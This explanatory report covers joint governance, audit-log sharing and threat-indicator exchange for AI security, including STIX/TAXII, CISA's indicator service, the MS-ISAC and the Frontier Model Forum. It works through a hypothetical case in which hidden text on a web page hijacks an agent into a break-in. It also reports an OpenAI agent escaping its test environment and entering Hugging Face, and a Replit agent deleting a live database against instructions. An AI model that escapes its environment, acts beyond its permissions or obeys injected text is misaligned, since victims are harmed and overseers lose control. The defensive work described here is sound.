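# Joint governance and shared audit data for AI security, and the standards for exchanging them

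## What organisations would share and govern together

An AI defence system consists of the software, rules and people that detect and stop attacks on or by AI systems, whether or not the defence itself uses AI. Organisations mostly run these systems separately, but an attack can pass through several organisations in a few minutes, leaving each with only its own part of the record. One answer is joint governance, in which several organisations set the rules of a defence together. Another is a shared audit network, in which organisations contribute audit records, or proofs about those records, and can examine what the others contribute. An audit record is a stored statement of what a system did, when, and under whose authority.

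No complete network of this kind appears to be running as of December 2026, but many of the parts exist, some in daily use and others only in trials or drafts. Companies exchange technical signs of attack, banks have tested joint fraud models, public logs record the certificates websites use to prove their identity, and engineers are drafting formats for recording what AI agents do. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks measures for improving AI security, drawing on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. Information and incident sharing came second in importance, behind a national deterrence strategy, and sixth in cost-effectiveness.

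### One intrusion, four sets of logs

In a hypothetical case, firm A, a wholesaler, operates an agent, an AI model that acts through software tools over many steps. The agent runs on servers that A rents from a cloud company, B. At each step it sends text to a model that developer D made and hosts, and gets text back. A has told the agent to compare suppliers' prices. The agent reads a web page with a line of hidden text, and eleven steps later it uses a leaked password to enter the order database of firm C. C has never dealt with A and gave no permission.

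- C's logs show the intrusion itself: the login, the commands, the files opened, the time, and the network address the traffic came from. That address belongs to B. Nothing in C's logs points to A or D.
- B can match the address to its customer A, and has records of network traffic and of servers starting and stopping. It normally cannot read the encrypted traffic, and has no way to know why A's software sent it.
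- D has every call to its model, with the text in, the text out, the time, the session and A's account. It does not see what the agent's tools then did, or what A's software did to the web page before passing it on.
- A has the instructions, the tool settings and, if it kept one, the agent trace: the ordered record of prompts, outputs, tool calls and results. A does not know what C lost, or whether agents belonging to D's other customers did the same thing that night.

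*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes the same split between victim, operator and model vendor, though without a separate cloud company. A has the most complete record of what happened, if its trace is complete. But a complete trace could also embarrass A the most, and C has no reason to take A's word. To tell whether A ordered the intrusion, the hidden text hijacked the agent, or the model produced the plan unprompted, someone has to line up the page as the agent received it, the model's next outputs, and the login at C. The page may be gone by then, a risk that *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) raises for injected instructions on third-party sites. The clocks may also be out of sync. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on incident reporting for agents, allows that there may be several partial accounts of what happened and no single one.

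In 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its own evaluation. Chocron and colleagues report that no one connected the attack to its source until the two investigations came together. According to *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), which covers this incident and others, the evaluation staff, corporate security, outside platforms and assessors "held different parts of the picture".

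Investigators can already solve such cases one at a time, given subpoenas and enough time. Chocron and colleagues concede that "the problem is throughput, not feasibility." The argument for a standing arrangement therefore depends on there being many such incidents. Their evidence for that is indirect, because it concerns the spread of agents rather than the number of break-ins. They cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40% of business applications will include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from under 5% in 2025.

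### Governing, sharing and standardising

Joint governance, sharing audit data and standardising are separate tasks. Governing a defence jointly means deciding who may change its rules, who may admit or expel members, and who may order a shutdown. Sharing audit data means letting another organisation read one's records, or at least check them. Standardising means agreeing on an interchange format, which is a structure and vocabulary that lets one organisation's software read another's records. Such a format is usually built around a schema, the formal list of its fields, their types and their permitted values.

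Joint governance, shared audit data and a common exchange standard can each exist without the others. A, B, C and D could sign a contract under which B must freeze a server whenever two of the others ask, without exchanging any logs. C could email its logs to D as a favour, in whatever format C's software produces. Or all four could adopt one schema because it makes their own tools cheaper to buy, without sharing any records.

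Governance needs its own treatment because the means of carrying out a shutdown order are spread across organisations. A can end the agent's process, B can cut off the server, D can suspend the account, and C can only block access to its own systems. *The Law of Stop* (2026) defines the design problem as how to divide stopping authority among such places, whose knowledge should count in using it, and what protects people when the stopping mechanism fails. Its analysis of past incidents found that when harm was physical or the system was agentic, the usual gap was in "the capacity to stop, not the authority to use it". An agreement on who may order a shutdown is therefore of little use until B and D have built the means to carry it out.

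Organisations also need to agree who holds authority, because records alone can't settle it. In *Federated Computing as Code (FCaC)*, Fenoglio and Treleaven (2026) imagine an auditor who asks why a system allowed an operation, under which rule, and who could have stopped it. If logs are incomplete or scattered, someone has to reconstruct the answer, which is impossible if the members never agreed who held authority. Fenoglio and Treleaven propose separating permission to take part from the procedures each member applies once work is under way. Members fix the permissions in advance in signed credentials that any of them can verify. The approach has been demonstrated as a proof of concept on a standard dataset of handwritten digits.

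For membership and rule-making, the political economist Elinor Ostrom left a serviceable checklist. She studied irrigation systems, fisheries and forests that their users had managed together for generations. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, carries her eight principles over to AI:

1. The group knows who belongs and what it holds in common.
2. What members must contribute fits what they take and the local conditions.
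3. Those whom the rules affect can help change them.
4. Monitors answer to the members.
5. Penalties start small and grow with the offence.
6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside authorities accept the group's right to organise itself.
8. Large systems govern in nested layers.

Garrido-Merchán, following Ostrom's later work, argues that although copying a record does not use it up the way drawing water does, the labour of curating, hosting and documenting shared information does run out. That seems right for a defence network, where analysts' hours are likely to be scarcer than data. The checklist does not specify how many members must agree to a change. One option is threshold approval, under which a change takes effect only when at least k of n members sign it.

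### Four kinds of shared data

Indicators, the technical signs of an attack, are the least sensitive data to share because they mostly describe the attacker. The *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* from NIST, the US standards institute, gives as examples the internet address of a server that controls malicious software, the fingerprint of a malicious file, and the subject line of a malicious email. But NIST warns that raw security logs can reveal what a defender can detect, and attackers then change their methods or pick another target. In the invented case, C could circulate the address it saw, but the address belongs to B, which may have rented it to somebody else by the morning.

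An incident report describes what happened, how it happened, and who was harmed. It may also cover a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) gives every public record a stable identifier, a source and a verbatim evidence quote, and notes what the source does not establish. It also separates realised harm from demonstrated capability. One of its cases is a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions not to make changes. The registry classifies a crafted email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data as a demonstration, because no source documented harm to a customer. General incident databases do not consistently record the credentials, tools and delegated authority behind such failures. Firms also do not disclose every incident,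 because a report identifies a victim and often a culprit, which damages reputations.

Sharing details of a software vulnerability is dangerous before the flaw is fixed, because attackers could use it against everyone who runs the software, and the people who need to know about it might leak it. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that both are also restricting access to their cryptographic research. These weaknesses are in the mathematics, so users must move to different algorithms, which takes far longer than installing a patch.

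Full agent traces are usually the most sensitive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including the plans an agent rejected. Such a trace can contain A's customer data, C's stolen files, a password that still works, and hints of how D trained its model. It can also contain the other three kinds of data. A vulnerability loses most of its value once everyone has installed the fix, but there is no comparable point at which a trade secret in a trace loses its value. The ranking has exceptions. For example, an unfixed flaw in a common operating system matters more than the trace of an agent ordering office supplies. Where several agents work together, the same document leaves it to whoever runs the coordinating software to keep the trail coherent across organisations,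 which would be A in the invented case.

NIST suggests sharing information more widely the less sensitive it is, with audiences ranging from named individuals inside one firm, through trusted partners and closed communities, to the public. Organisations can put a handling label on each record to show the recipient who else may see it.

### Proving a record without showing it

Hash functions can resolve some of the conflict between checking and secrecy. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for the common SHA-256), which NIST compares to a fingerprint of the file. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash, work back from a hash to an input, or find a second input that matches a given one. So A can give C the hash of its trace now and show the trace itself only if a court demands it, and C can then confirm that A has not altered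 it since. Hashes can also reveal changes to a log. If rᵢ is the i-th entry and H the hash function, each entry carries hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁), so a change to one old entry alters every later hash. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design tested in simulation, links its log entries this way and stores only hashes of what the agent passed to its tools. This hides long texts well, but someone may be able to recover a short one by hashing every likely value and looking for a match. Hash functions can also become less secure over time. NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011, according to its *Hash Functions* page.

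Whoever controls the whole of a hash-chained log can rewrite it from the start and recompute every hash. A digital signature ties the log to a signer, who uses a private key to produce a mark that anyone can check with the matching public key. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, the mark assures the reader that the claimed signatory signed the data and that nobody has modified it since. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, a recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence, and the signer cannot easily disown it. If A signs its log and gives C a copy each night, A can no longer quietly replace the log, though it could still have written something false or left out the worst entry. When records must stand up for years, the signature algorithm may fail before a dispute is over. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced do not affect NIST's post-quantum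 standards, which NIST extended to signatures in August 2024, and the two firms plan to move their systems to such standards by the middle of 2027. They have not named the algorithms at risk, so new audit records would be safer under the post-quantum standards.

### Central body, club or federation

Organisations that want to pool any of this can arrange themselves in roughly three ways.

| | Central body | Membership club | Federation |
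|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | The body, in one store | Each member, plus whatever the club collects and circulates | Each member; questions, proofs or results travel instead |
| Who decides | The body's operator | The members, usually through a board | Each member over its own systems, all of them over the common rules |
| If one member fails | Little changes, but if the body fails everything stops | The others lose its contributions, and a leak exposes what it had received | Its part of the record goes missing, perhaps the part that mattered |

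A clearinghouse is a central body that receives reports, checks and ranks them, and passes them to those who must act. The usual club is an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), through which an industry exchanges security information. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes an ISAC for AI, with five leading developers, four data-centre operators and the US security agencies as members. B and D might well be admitted, but A and C would not. Excluding C is a problem because it is the firm that saw the attack.

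A federation can be centralised, hierarchical or peer-to-peer, according to a 2019 NIST draft on linking clouds, and one with a hub has some of the weakness of a central body. Even when raw data stays inside each organisation, the statistics, predictions and other results can leak sensitive information, as Fenoglio and Treleaven point out, so the agreement has to cover those too.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (August 2026) give the fullest account of federated governance for agents in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a paper for Australia's industry department. They sort deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations follow a shared framework while each governs its own agents. Open environments have no shared framework. The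 federated framework has an agreement layer, which settles obligations, liability and disputes, and an infrastructure layer, which contains the common message formats, identity systems and monitoring.

Such arrangements differ, on their account, in whether the participants or a single mediating party set the framework, and in whether the participants' interests are cooperative or divergent. In a 2025 trial run by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns but not customer data. That arrangement was participant-governed and cooperative. A buyer's agent bargaining with a supplier's agent under a standing contract would be participant-governed and divergent, though for now the supplier's side is usually a person. An arrangement in which a business lets trusted customers' agents use its service agent on its own terms is mediator-governed and cooperative.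 Competition between rival pricing agents on an online marketplace is mediator-governed and divergent.

A joint defence does not fit neatly into that scheme. During the intrusion, C wants it to stop, and presumably so do the other three. Afterwards, they argue about who pays. A and C also had no prior agreement, so in the scheme's terms the intrusion took place in an open environment. A federation could have covered it only if A and C had both joined beforehand, or if B and D had bound their customers through their terms of service, which would make B and D the mediators.

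For audit data, Reid and colleagues propose that each organisation keep and sign its own segment of the log, and that a shared identity system link the segments. They note that a signature "does not prove the action happened", only that the participant committed to the accuracy of the record. That record can be checked against another organisation's log, but only where both organisations observed the same event.

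Any version of this faces familiar coordination problems. Members may use what others contribute and give nothing in return. Sharing may expose a firm to liability unless what it sent falls under a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects those who share from specified claims. *AI Integrity* notes that existing antitrust safe harbours do not necessarily cover reports of attacks such as data poisoning. D's rivals would like to see D's records for reasons unrelated to security. Members may distrust whoever operates the shared system, especially if the operator is a government or a competitor. The records may also be incompatible. *AI Identity* (2026) surveyed audit formats for agents in April and found none with broad adoption. Even with a common format, Reid and colleagues observe, a field labelled "authorised" can mean different things to the sender and the recipient.

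## Automated exchange of cyber-threat indicators

Organisations have exchanged cyber-threat indicators by machine for about a decade, longer than they have exchanged most other data a shared defence would need. The formats work reasonably well. Getting enough organisations to contribute, and to contribute useful indicators, has been much harder, and US government auditors have tracked this problem year by year.

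Much of the exchange happens through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). The US government began encouraging critical industries to form them in 1998, and banks, electricity companies, hospitals and many others now have one. A member that spots an attack reports it to the ISAC's analysts, who check the report, compare it with others, usually remove the member's name and decide how widely it may be shared. They then send it to the other members, as a written alert for people or as indicators for machines. As proposed, an AI-specific ISAC would work the same way.

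### STIX and TAXII

STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a machine-readable format for threat indicators, and TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is the protocol that delivers them. With both in place, nobody has to copy a hostile address from an email alert into a firewall by hand. The standards body OASIS maintains both standards, each at version 2.1.

A STIX file describes an attack as a set of objects. Some objects hold raw observations, such as an internet address or a file, and others hold an analyst's conclusions, such as a campaign, a piece of malware or an indicator. A relationship is also an object, with a source, a target and a verb. For example, a relationship can state that an indicator "indicates" a piece of malware. One organisation can therefore assert a link between two objects that others published.

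Every object has an identifier made of its type and a long number, usually random, so organisations can create objects without coordinating and their identifiers will almost never clash. An object's creator can correct it by publishing a new version under the same identifier with a later modification time, or withdraw it by publishing a version marked as revoked.

A TAXII server stores objects in collections and controls who may read or write to each collection. Members' software adds new objects to a collection or retrieves those added since it last checked.

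Handling labels usually follow the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), maintained by FIRST, an association of incident-response teams. RED restricts information to the individual recipients. AMBER lets them share it on a need-to-know basis within their organisation and with its clients, while AMBER+STRICT limits sharing to the organisation. GREEN allows sharing within the wider community, and CLEAR allows sharing with anyone. The labels do not technically prevent recipients from sharing information more widely, although doing so breaks an agreement.

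### One address on its way to a firewall

In the invented case, an agent belonging to firm A broke into firm C from an address that belongs to the cloud company B. If C and another firm, E, belong to the same ISAC, C can warn E with an object like this:

```json
{
  "type": "indicator",
  "spec_version": "2.1",
  "id": "indicator--3f6c1a52-9b0e-4d7a-8c41-5e2f7a90d1b6",
  "created": "2026-12-01T02:40:00.000Z",
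  "modified": "2026-12-01T02:40:00.000Z",
  "indicator_types": ["malicious-activity"],
  "pattern": "[ipv4-addr:value = '203.0.113.7']",
  "pattern_type": "stix",
  "valid_from": "2026-12-01T02:15:00Z",
  "valid_until": "2026-12-03T02:15:00Z",
  "confidence": 70,
  "object_marking_refs": [
    "marking-definition--34098fce-860f-48ae-8e50-ebd3cc5e41da"
  ]
}
```

The pattern matches any traffic involving one address, and the long string at the end is the standard identifier for the GREEN label.

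1. C's software posts the object to a collection on the ISAC's TAXII server, which records when it arrived.
2. E's software, which checks every ten minutes, asks for new objects and receives this one.
3. E's threat-intelligence platform, a program that collects and sorts indicators, reads the label and compares C's confidence of 70 with E's own minimum, say 60. It also checks that the address isn't one E depends on.
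4. The platform turns the pattern into a firewall rule that drops traffic to and from 203.0.113.7 until 3 December.
5. When the firewall blocks a connection, E can post a "sighting" object to tell the others that the attacker has tried there too.

B might rent the address to an innocent shop on 2 December. C should then revoke the indicator, and E's platform should delete the rule ten minutes later. If C forgets, E blocks the shop for another day.

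In practice the fourth step often fails. Officials told the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security that security products support the latest STIX and TAXII versions inconsistently (DHS OIG, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, 2025). Firewalls are less likely to have sharing functions than threat-intelligence platforms, which few federal agencies have adopted.

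### The US government's free exchange

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) created Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016. It is free and voluntary, and open to federal agencies, local governments, companies, ISACs and foreign partners. CISA hides the contributors' identities and passes on what it receives in real time. One collection is for every participant, another for federal agencies, and a third, much smaller, for organisations that sign a separate agreement. DHS OIG published these yearly figures, in which "indicators" also includes defensive measures:

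| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 104 | not given |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1,732,389 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1,052,596 |
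| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10,281,582 |

Two contributors account for most of the collapse in 2022 and the recovery in 2024. A federal agency that had shared about 9 million indicators stopped in 2022 because of unspecified security concerns, according to The Record's report on the inspector general's 2024 audit. In March 2024, a commercial security platform joined and began forwarding its customers' indicators. It supplied 89% of that year's public collection and 83% of the federal one. Each share is about 4.4 million indicators, so they are probably the same ones counted twice. Without that platform, the 2024 total would be roughly 1.5 million, not far above the 2023 total. The platform's many customers make the data more varied than the membership list suggests, but AIS would lose nearly all of it if that one company left.

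The auditors have mostly blamed weak outreach. DHS OIG (2020) asked CISA to hire staff for training and recruitment and to get participants to share more. DHS OIG (2022) found limited progress on the quality of the information. The 2024 audit found that CISA still had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. CISA began writing a strategy with measures of quality in September 2024 but had not finished it when the auditors returned in 2025.

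CISA also had no approved plan for AIS if the 2015 information-sharing law behind it expired. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or about $114,000 a year for each of the 105 participants. CISA accepted the auditors' recommendation to weigh costs against benefits, set a deadline of 30 June 2026, and said it had no near-term plans to close the service.

Poor outreach can explain why few organisations joined AIS, but it explains less well why about two-thirds of the participants left a free service. The participants the auditors interviewed called AIS useful, but only 10 of the 135 they approached gave any feedback, and all 10 were private firms. Some organisations use other channels. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) found that sharing had improved across the government in 2023 and 2024, and it lists email, websites,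 written reports and meetings alongside AIS. The Treasury did not use AIS to receive indicators, and in May 2024 it launched its own feed for financial institutions.

CISA sent 2,315 classified indicators to a small number of infrastructure companies in 2023 and none in 2024, because it decided that the results did not justify the cost in technology and labour. This is a discouraging precedent for Gekker and colleagues, who want governments to share classified threat intelligence with AI labs. The two cases may not be closely comparable, since there are few leading labs and governments could brief them on particular attackers instead of sending indicators in bulk.

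### Copied, late and wrong indicators

Comparisons of threat feeds find surprisingly little overlap. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen et al., 2020) compared the indicators of two leading commercial vendors. For 22 attacker groups that both vendors said they tracked, the average overlap was only 2.5% to 4%. Each vendor evidently sees a small part of what a group does, which is an argument for pooling indicators.

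But pooled feeds can also accumulate duplicates. The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), which serves state and local governments, reviewed its sources in 2024 and removed several, including some federal ones. Those federal sources had supplied over 35% of the incoming data, but on average less than 2% of that data was unique and shareable, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*. The Center, a nonprofit that runs the MS-ISAC, also says that most of what CISA sent to state and local bodies had come from the MS-ISAC. If so, some of the duplicates may have been the MS-ISAC's own data.

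Late indicators are as common a problem as duplicate ones. Griffioen, Booij and Doerr (2020), in *Quality Evaluation of Cyber Threat Intelligence Feeds*, found that most indicators in the open feeds they followed had been active for at least 20 days before a feed listed them. When the two commercial vendors listed the same indicator, one was on average a month behind the other. *Discerning Reliable Cyber Threat Indicators for Timely Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2023) describes work in which Twitter captured some malware families, such as Emotet, better than other threat feeds did.

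Old indicators do harm as well, because they block people who have since taken over an address. *Decaying Indicators of Compromise* (2018) proposes letting each indicator's score fall with age:

score(t) = base × (1 − (t/τ)^(1/δ))

Here t is the time since someone last saw the indicator in use, τ is the age at which the score reaches zero, and δ sets how quickly the score falls early on. If a rented cloud address starts with a score of 80 and has a τ of ten days, its score after five days is 40 with δ = 1 and 23 with δ = 2. A malicious file's hash should have a much longer τ, because the file stays malicious.

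Recipients appear to find sorting indicators a bigger problem than volume alone. Participants told CISA that they struggle to pick out the indicators that matter to their own sector, and some of their sensors can hold only a limited number. CISA now attaches an opinion score to everything it shares through AIS so that recipients can set their own cut-off. The 14 professionals whom Bouwman and colleagues interviewed seemed to care more about saving analysts' time than about catching every threat. Even a free feed uses staff time if someone has to spend a day a week cleaning it, which may be why organisations left AIS.

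### Ten firms with one report each

Free riding is the other standard explanation for thin contributions. Suppose ten firms each hold one report. Sharing it costs a firm 5, in analysts' and lawyers' time, and each report is worth 1 to every other firm. If all ten share, each receives nine reports and nets 9 − 5 = 4. A firm that withholds while the other nine share gets the full 9. If k of the other firms share, the payoffs are:

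| | Everyone may read | Only contributors may read |
|---|---|---|
| The firm shares | k − 5 | k − 5 |
| The firm withholds | k | 0 |

If every firm can read the shared indicators, each firm does better by 5 when it withholds its own, whatever the others do. All ten therefore withhold and gain nothing, though they would have gained 40 in total by sharing. If only contributors can read the indicators, a firm that stops sharing while the other nine continue loses 4, so all ten keep sharing.

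Such a club is hard to start. With m contributors, each nets m − 6, so they lose money until there are six and gain only once there are seven. Someone, perhaps a government or a large founding member, has to cover the early losses.

If legal risk raises the cost of sharing from 5 to 10, each firm in the full club of ten nets 9 − 10 = −1, and the club dissolves. Members would then gain only if there were at least twelve of them. A safe harbour that brings the cost back down would make sharing worthwhile for the original ten again.

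Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, reach the same basic result with a fuller model. Sharing lets a firm reach a given level of security more cheaply, but without some incentive each firm tries to free-ride on the others' spending. When firms can adjust their own defences, which the ten-firm example holds fixed, those that share spend less on security, and overall security can rise or fall. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, add competition for customers and find that sharing and security investment rise together, and that sharing is more valuable in more competitive industries. The two papers don't settle whether sharing makes firms complacent, since the answer depends on how each model treats competition.

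AIS is close to the "everyone may read" column, and the arithmetic predicts its dependence on one or two contributors. It does not predict the loss of readers, because reading is always worthwhile in that column. For many of them, AIS must have stopped being worth using, most likely because of the sorting problems described in the complaints.

If only contributors may read shared indicators, a firm can keep its access by sending in junk. *Beyond Free Riding* (2017) therefore proposes judging members by the quality of what they share: whether an indicator is correct, relevant to the community, useful for detecting attacks, and different from what others have already sent. In the ten-firm example, a duplicate is worth 0 to everyone, however much work it took to prepare. However, someone has to score the indicators, and a score for relevance would be easy to dispute.

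### The Multi-State ISAC without federal money

The MS-ISAC has changed, more or less by accident, from an exchange that was free to anyone eligible into one that charges for most of its services. Other ISACs rely on dues. The Washington Examiner's *Washington limits states' access to critical cyber resources* explains that federal money kept this one free because governments can't raise their prices to cover security costs. Its budget was $27 million a year, according to StateScoop. The Department of Homeland Security cancelled part of the funding in March 2025, and the rest ended that September.

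The MS-ISAC had 18,574 members, including all 56 states and territories, on the day its funding ended. Eight months later Cybersecurity Dive counted 5,618, a fall of about 70%. *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community* (Kizzee, 2026) presents passing 5,000 paid-for members as an achievement, and it may be one given how little notice the organisation had. More than half of the 5,618 are local bodies whose state pays for them. When Washington State left because of a budget deficit, nearly 500 local organisations lost access at once. Kentucky decided membership wasn't worth the price.

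The fee buys timely information. According to the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*, non-members still get indicators labelled CLEAR, which come from open sources or have stopped turning up in members' cases. They get analysts' reports about two weeks after members do, and security advisories typically within 72 hours. Delay is an effective way to exclude non-payers because indicators lose value quickly, but it also leaves a small town's water utility relying on outdated indicators to block attacks.

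The data seems to have suffered less than the membership. The MS-ISAC still collects from about 400,000 devices and nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors, with slight dips since governments began to leave, and its chief executive says the intelligence is as good as before. The Center has an obvious interest in saying so while it recruits, but the claim is still plausible because sensors produce most of the data automatically and many of the bodies that left probably only read it. Those bodies are now less protected, and their absence would not show up in the network's statistics.

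The Center for Internet Security spent roughly $1 million a month supporting the MS-ISAC in 2025 and won't say how long it will continue. Of 1,592 members with annual budgets below $25 million, 254 receive free or discounted membership. In June 2026 FEMA, the federal disaster agency, let governments use cybersecurity grants to buy the Center's services individually but not as a bundled membership, according to the Center's *Cybersecurity Grant Funding* (2026). The Center's undated *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* announces that the grants can now pay for membership, so FEMA appears to have reversed its position. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a law to restore federal funding, at $50 million a year. An interim governance board now gives paying members more say in policy.

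On 3 September 2026, the Center for Internet Security and OpenAI announced a pilot with the MS-ISAC. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), an initial group of public bodies and water systems will get access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models, with training and hands-on help. They will use the models to find weaknesses in their systems, confirm which ones are real, and decide what to fix first. The Center (2026) promises guidance and lessons for other governments but has announced no results yet.

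StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* cites a 2024 survey in which 80% of responding local governments had fewer than five dedicated security staff. The pilot tests whether AI helps small teams like these defend themselves, but neither organisation has described any new exchange of records, among the participants or with OpenAI. The pilot could still matter for sharing if the models prove good at sorting indicators, a step many recipients struggle with.

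### What an indicator leaves out about an agent

C's warning about 203.0.113.7 is valid STIX but omits almost everything that made the intrusion unusual. STIX 2.1 has standard objects for malware, tools, user accounts, running processes and network traffic, but none for an AI model and its version, an instruction to an agent, a tool call, or the permission under which the agent acted. Its threat-actor object is for people and groups with malicious intent, which doesn't describe firm A, whose agent was comparing prices when it read a line of hidden text. C or A could record these details in a free-text note, but E's software couldn't act on it.

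Patterns also work poorly against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. A pattern can match the exact sentence injected into a web page, or the hash of the whole page. But if the attacker rewords the sentence, neither will match, even though the new wording has the same effect on the model.

MITRE ATLAS fills part of the gap. The US nonprofit MITRE publishes this catalogue of the ways attackers target AI systems, and modelled it on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of conventional attacks. ATLAS gives each technique a stable code and includes case studies of real incidents and research demonstrations. Prompt injection through outside content has the code AML.T0051.001, and later additions cover attacks on agents, such as stealing data through an agent's own tools. A STIX object for an attack technique can cite its ATLAS code, so C and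 E can at least agree on what kind of attack they are discussing. But the code does not record which instruction the agent followed, at which step, or whether anyone had authorised the login that came next.

STIX allows extensions, so a group of organisations could define the missing objects and publish a schema for them. Software that doesn't know the extension can store the new fields but not use them, much as older firewalls can do little with STIX 2.1 today. No AI extension seems to have come into general use. A useful one would need to record the model, the source of each instruction, the tool calls in order and the permissions in force. Such a record is most of an agent trace, which A has far more reason to withhold than C has to withhold an address.

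## Information sharing among competing AI developers

The attacker who hid the text that hijacked firm A's agent has probably tried it on agents that run on other companies' models. Developer D has records of what its own model received and returned, and its rivals have the same records for theirs. If they shared these records, they would learn far more than they could from a blocked address. But they compete for the same customers, and a good account of how a model fails also reveals a fair amount about the model.

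### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The main standing channel between leading developers runs through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three classes of information, which the Forum set out in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

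- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security. They include poisoned training data and jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards forbid.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who is behind an attempt, how they got in, and ordinary cyber indicators.
- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to build biological weapons, attacking computer systems or operating autonomously.

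In the invented case, D could report the hidden text as a vulnerability and the web page that carried it as a threat, without naming A. The other members would have to rely on D's account of what happened. The Forum's members exchange findings, which is well short of a shared audit network. Its public descriptions do not mention agent traces, audit logs, or any right for one member to inspect another's records.

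Recipients may use the information only for nine listed safety or security purposes, including threat detection, incident response, model evaluations and safety research. The hardest to police is probably "safe development of models", which lets a firm generate training data to close a known safety gap. A firm that trained on jailbreaks shared by a competitor might also improve its model in other respects, and the competitor would have no way of telling.

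The Forum leaves more general AI problems to other channels, and commercial data such as prices falls outside the three classes. According to Frontier Model Forum slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, the Forum also takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. It warns against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a duty to report to a regulator, because firms would then share less.

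The details of the exchange are mostly private. The Forum mentions protocols for each class of information, and legal and technical infrastructure that protects intellectual property and keeps members within antitrust law, but it has not published a schema. Before the agreement, it tried the idea on material its members were publishing anyway, helping to notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published its threat reports.

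Six contributors is a small number for an agreement of this kind. At the costs and values in the earlier ten-firm example, six would only break even, so the agreement is worthwhile only if its reports are more valuable or cost less to share than in that example. The Forum makes a similar argument for its narrow scope, which it says brings together the teams that build the fixes and gets them the information they need.

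### What the members have shared

In its *Progress Update* of February 2026, the Forum reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the channel to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are questions about subjects such as biology or computer security that either a student or an attacker might ask. In May it called the first year's results promising and credited the exchange with concrete improvements at member firms.

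Outsiders can check almost none of this. The Forum has not published a count of reports, an example of an attack that a shared report stopped, or a figure for how quickly members act. Its *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three public updates since March 2025. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online forum, reports finding no public copy of the agreement in a search for how it would be enforced. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a member that receives reports but never shares any faces consequences. The Forum has good reason to keep working jailbreaks secret, but a yearly count of reports would be of little use to attackers. CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing looks bad in places largely because auditors publish its figures.

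Outsiders know a little more about efforts to stop distillation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that in distillation, one model learns to replicate another by training on its outputs. Developers routinely use the method on their own models, but they object when someone else violates their terms of service by querying their models on a huge scale to build a competitor. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the three firms were sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts.

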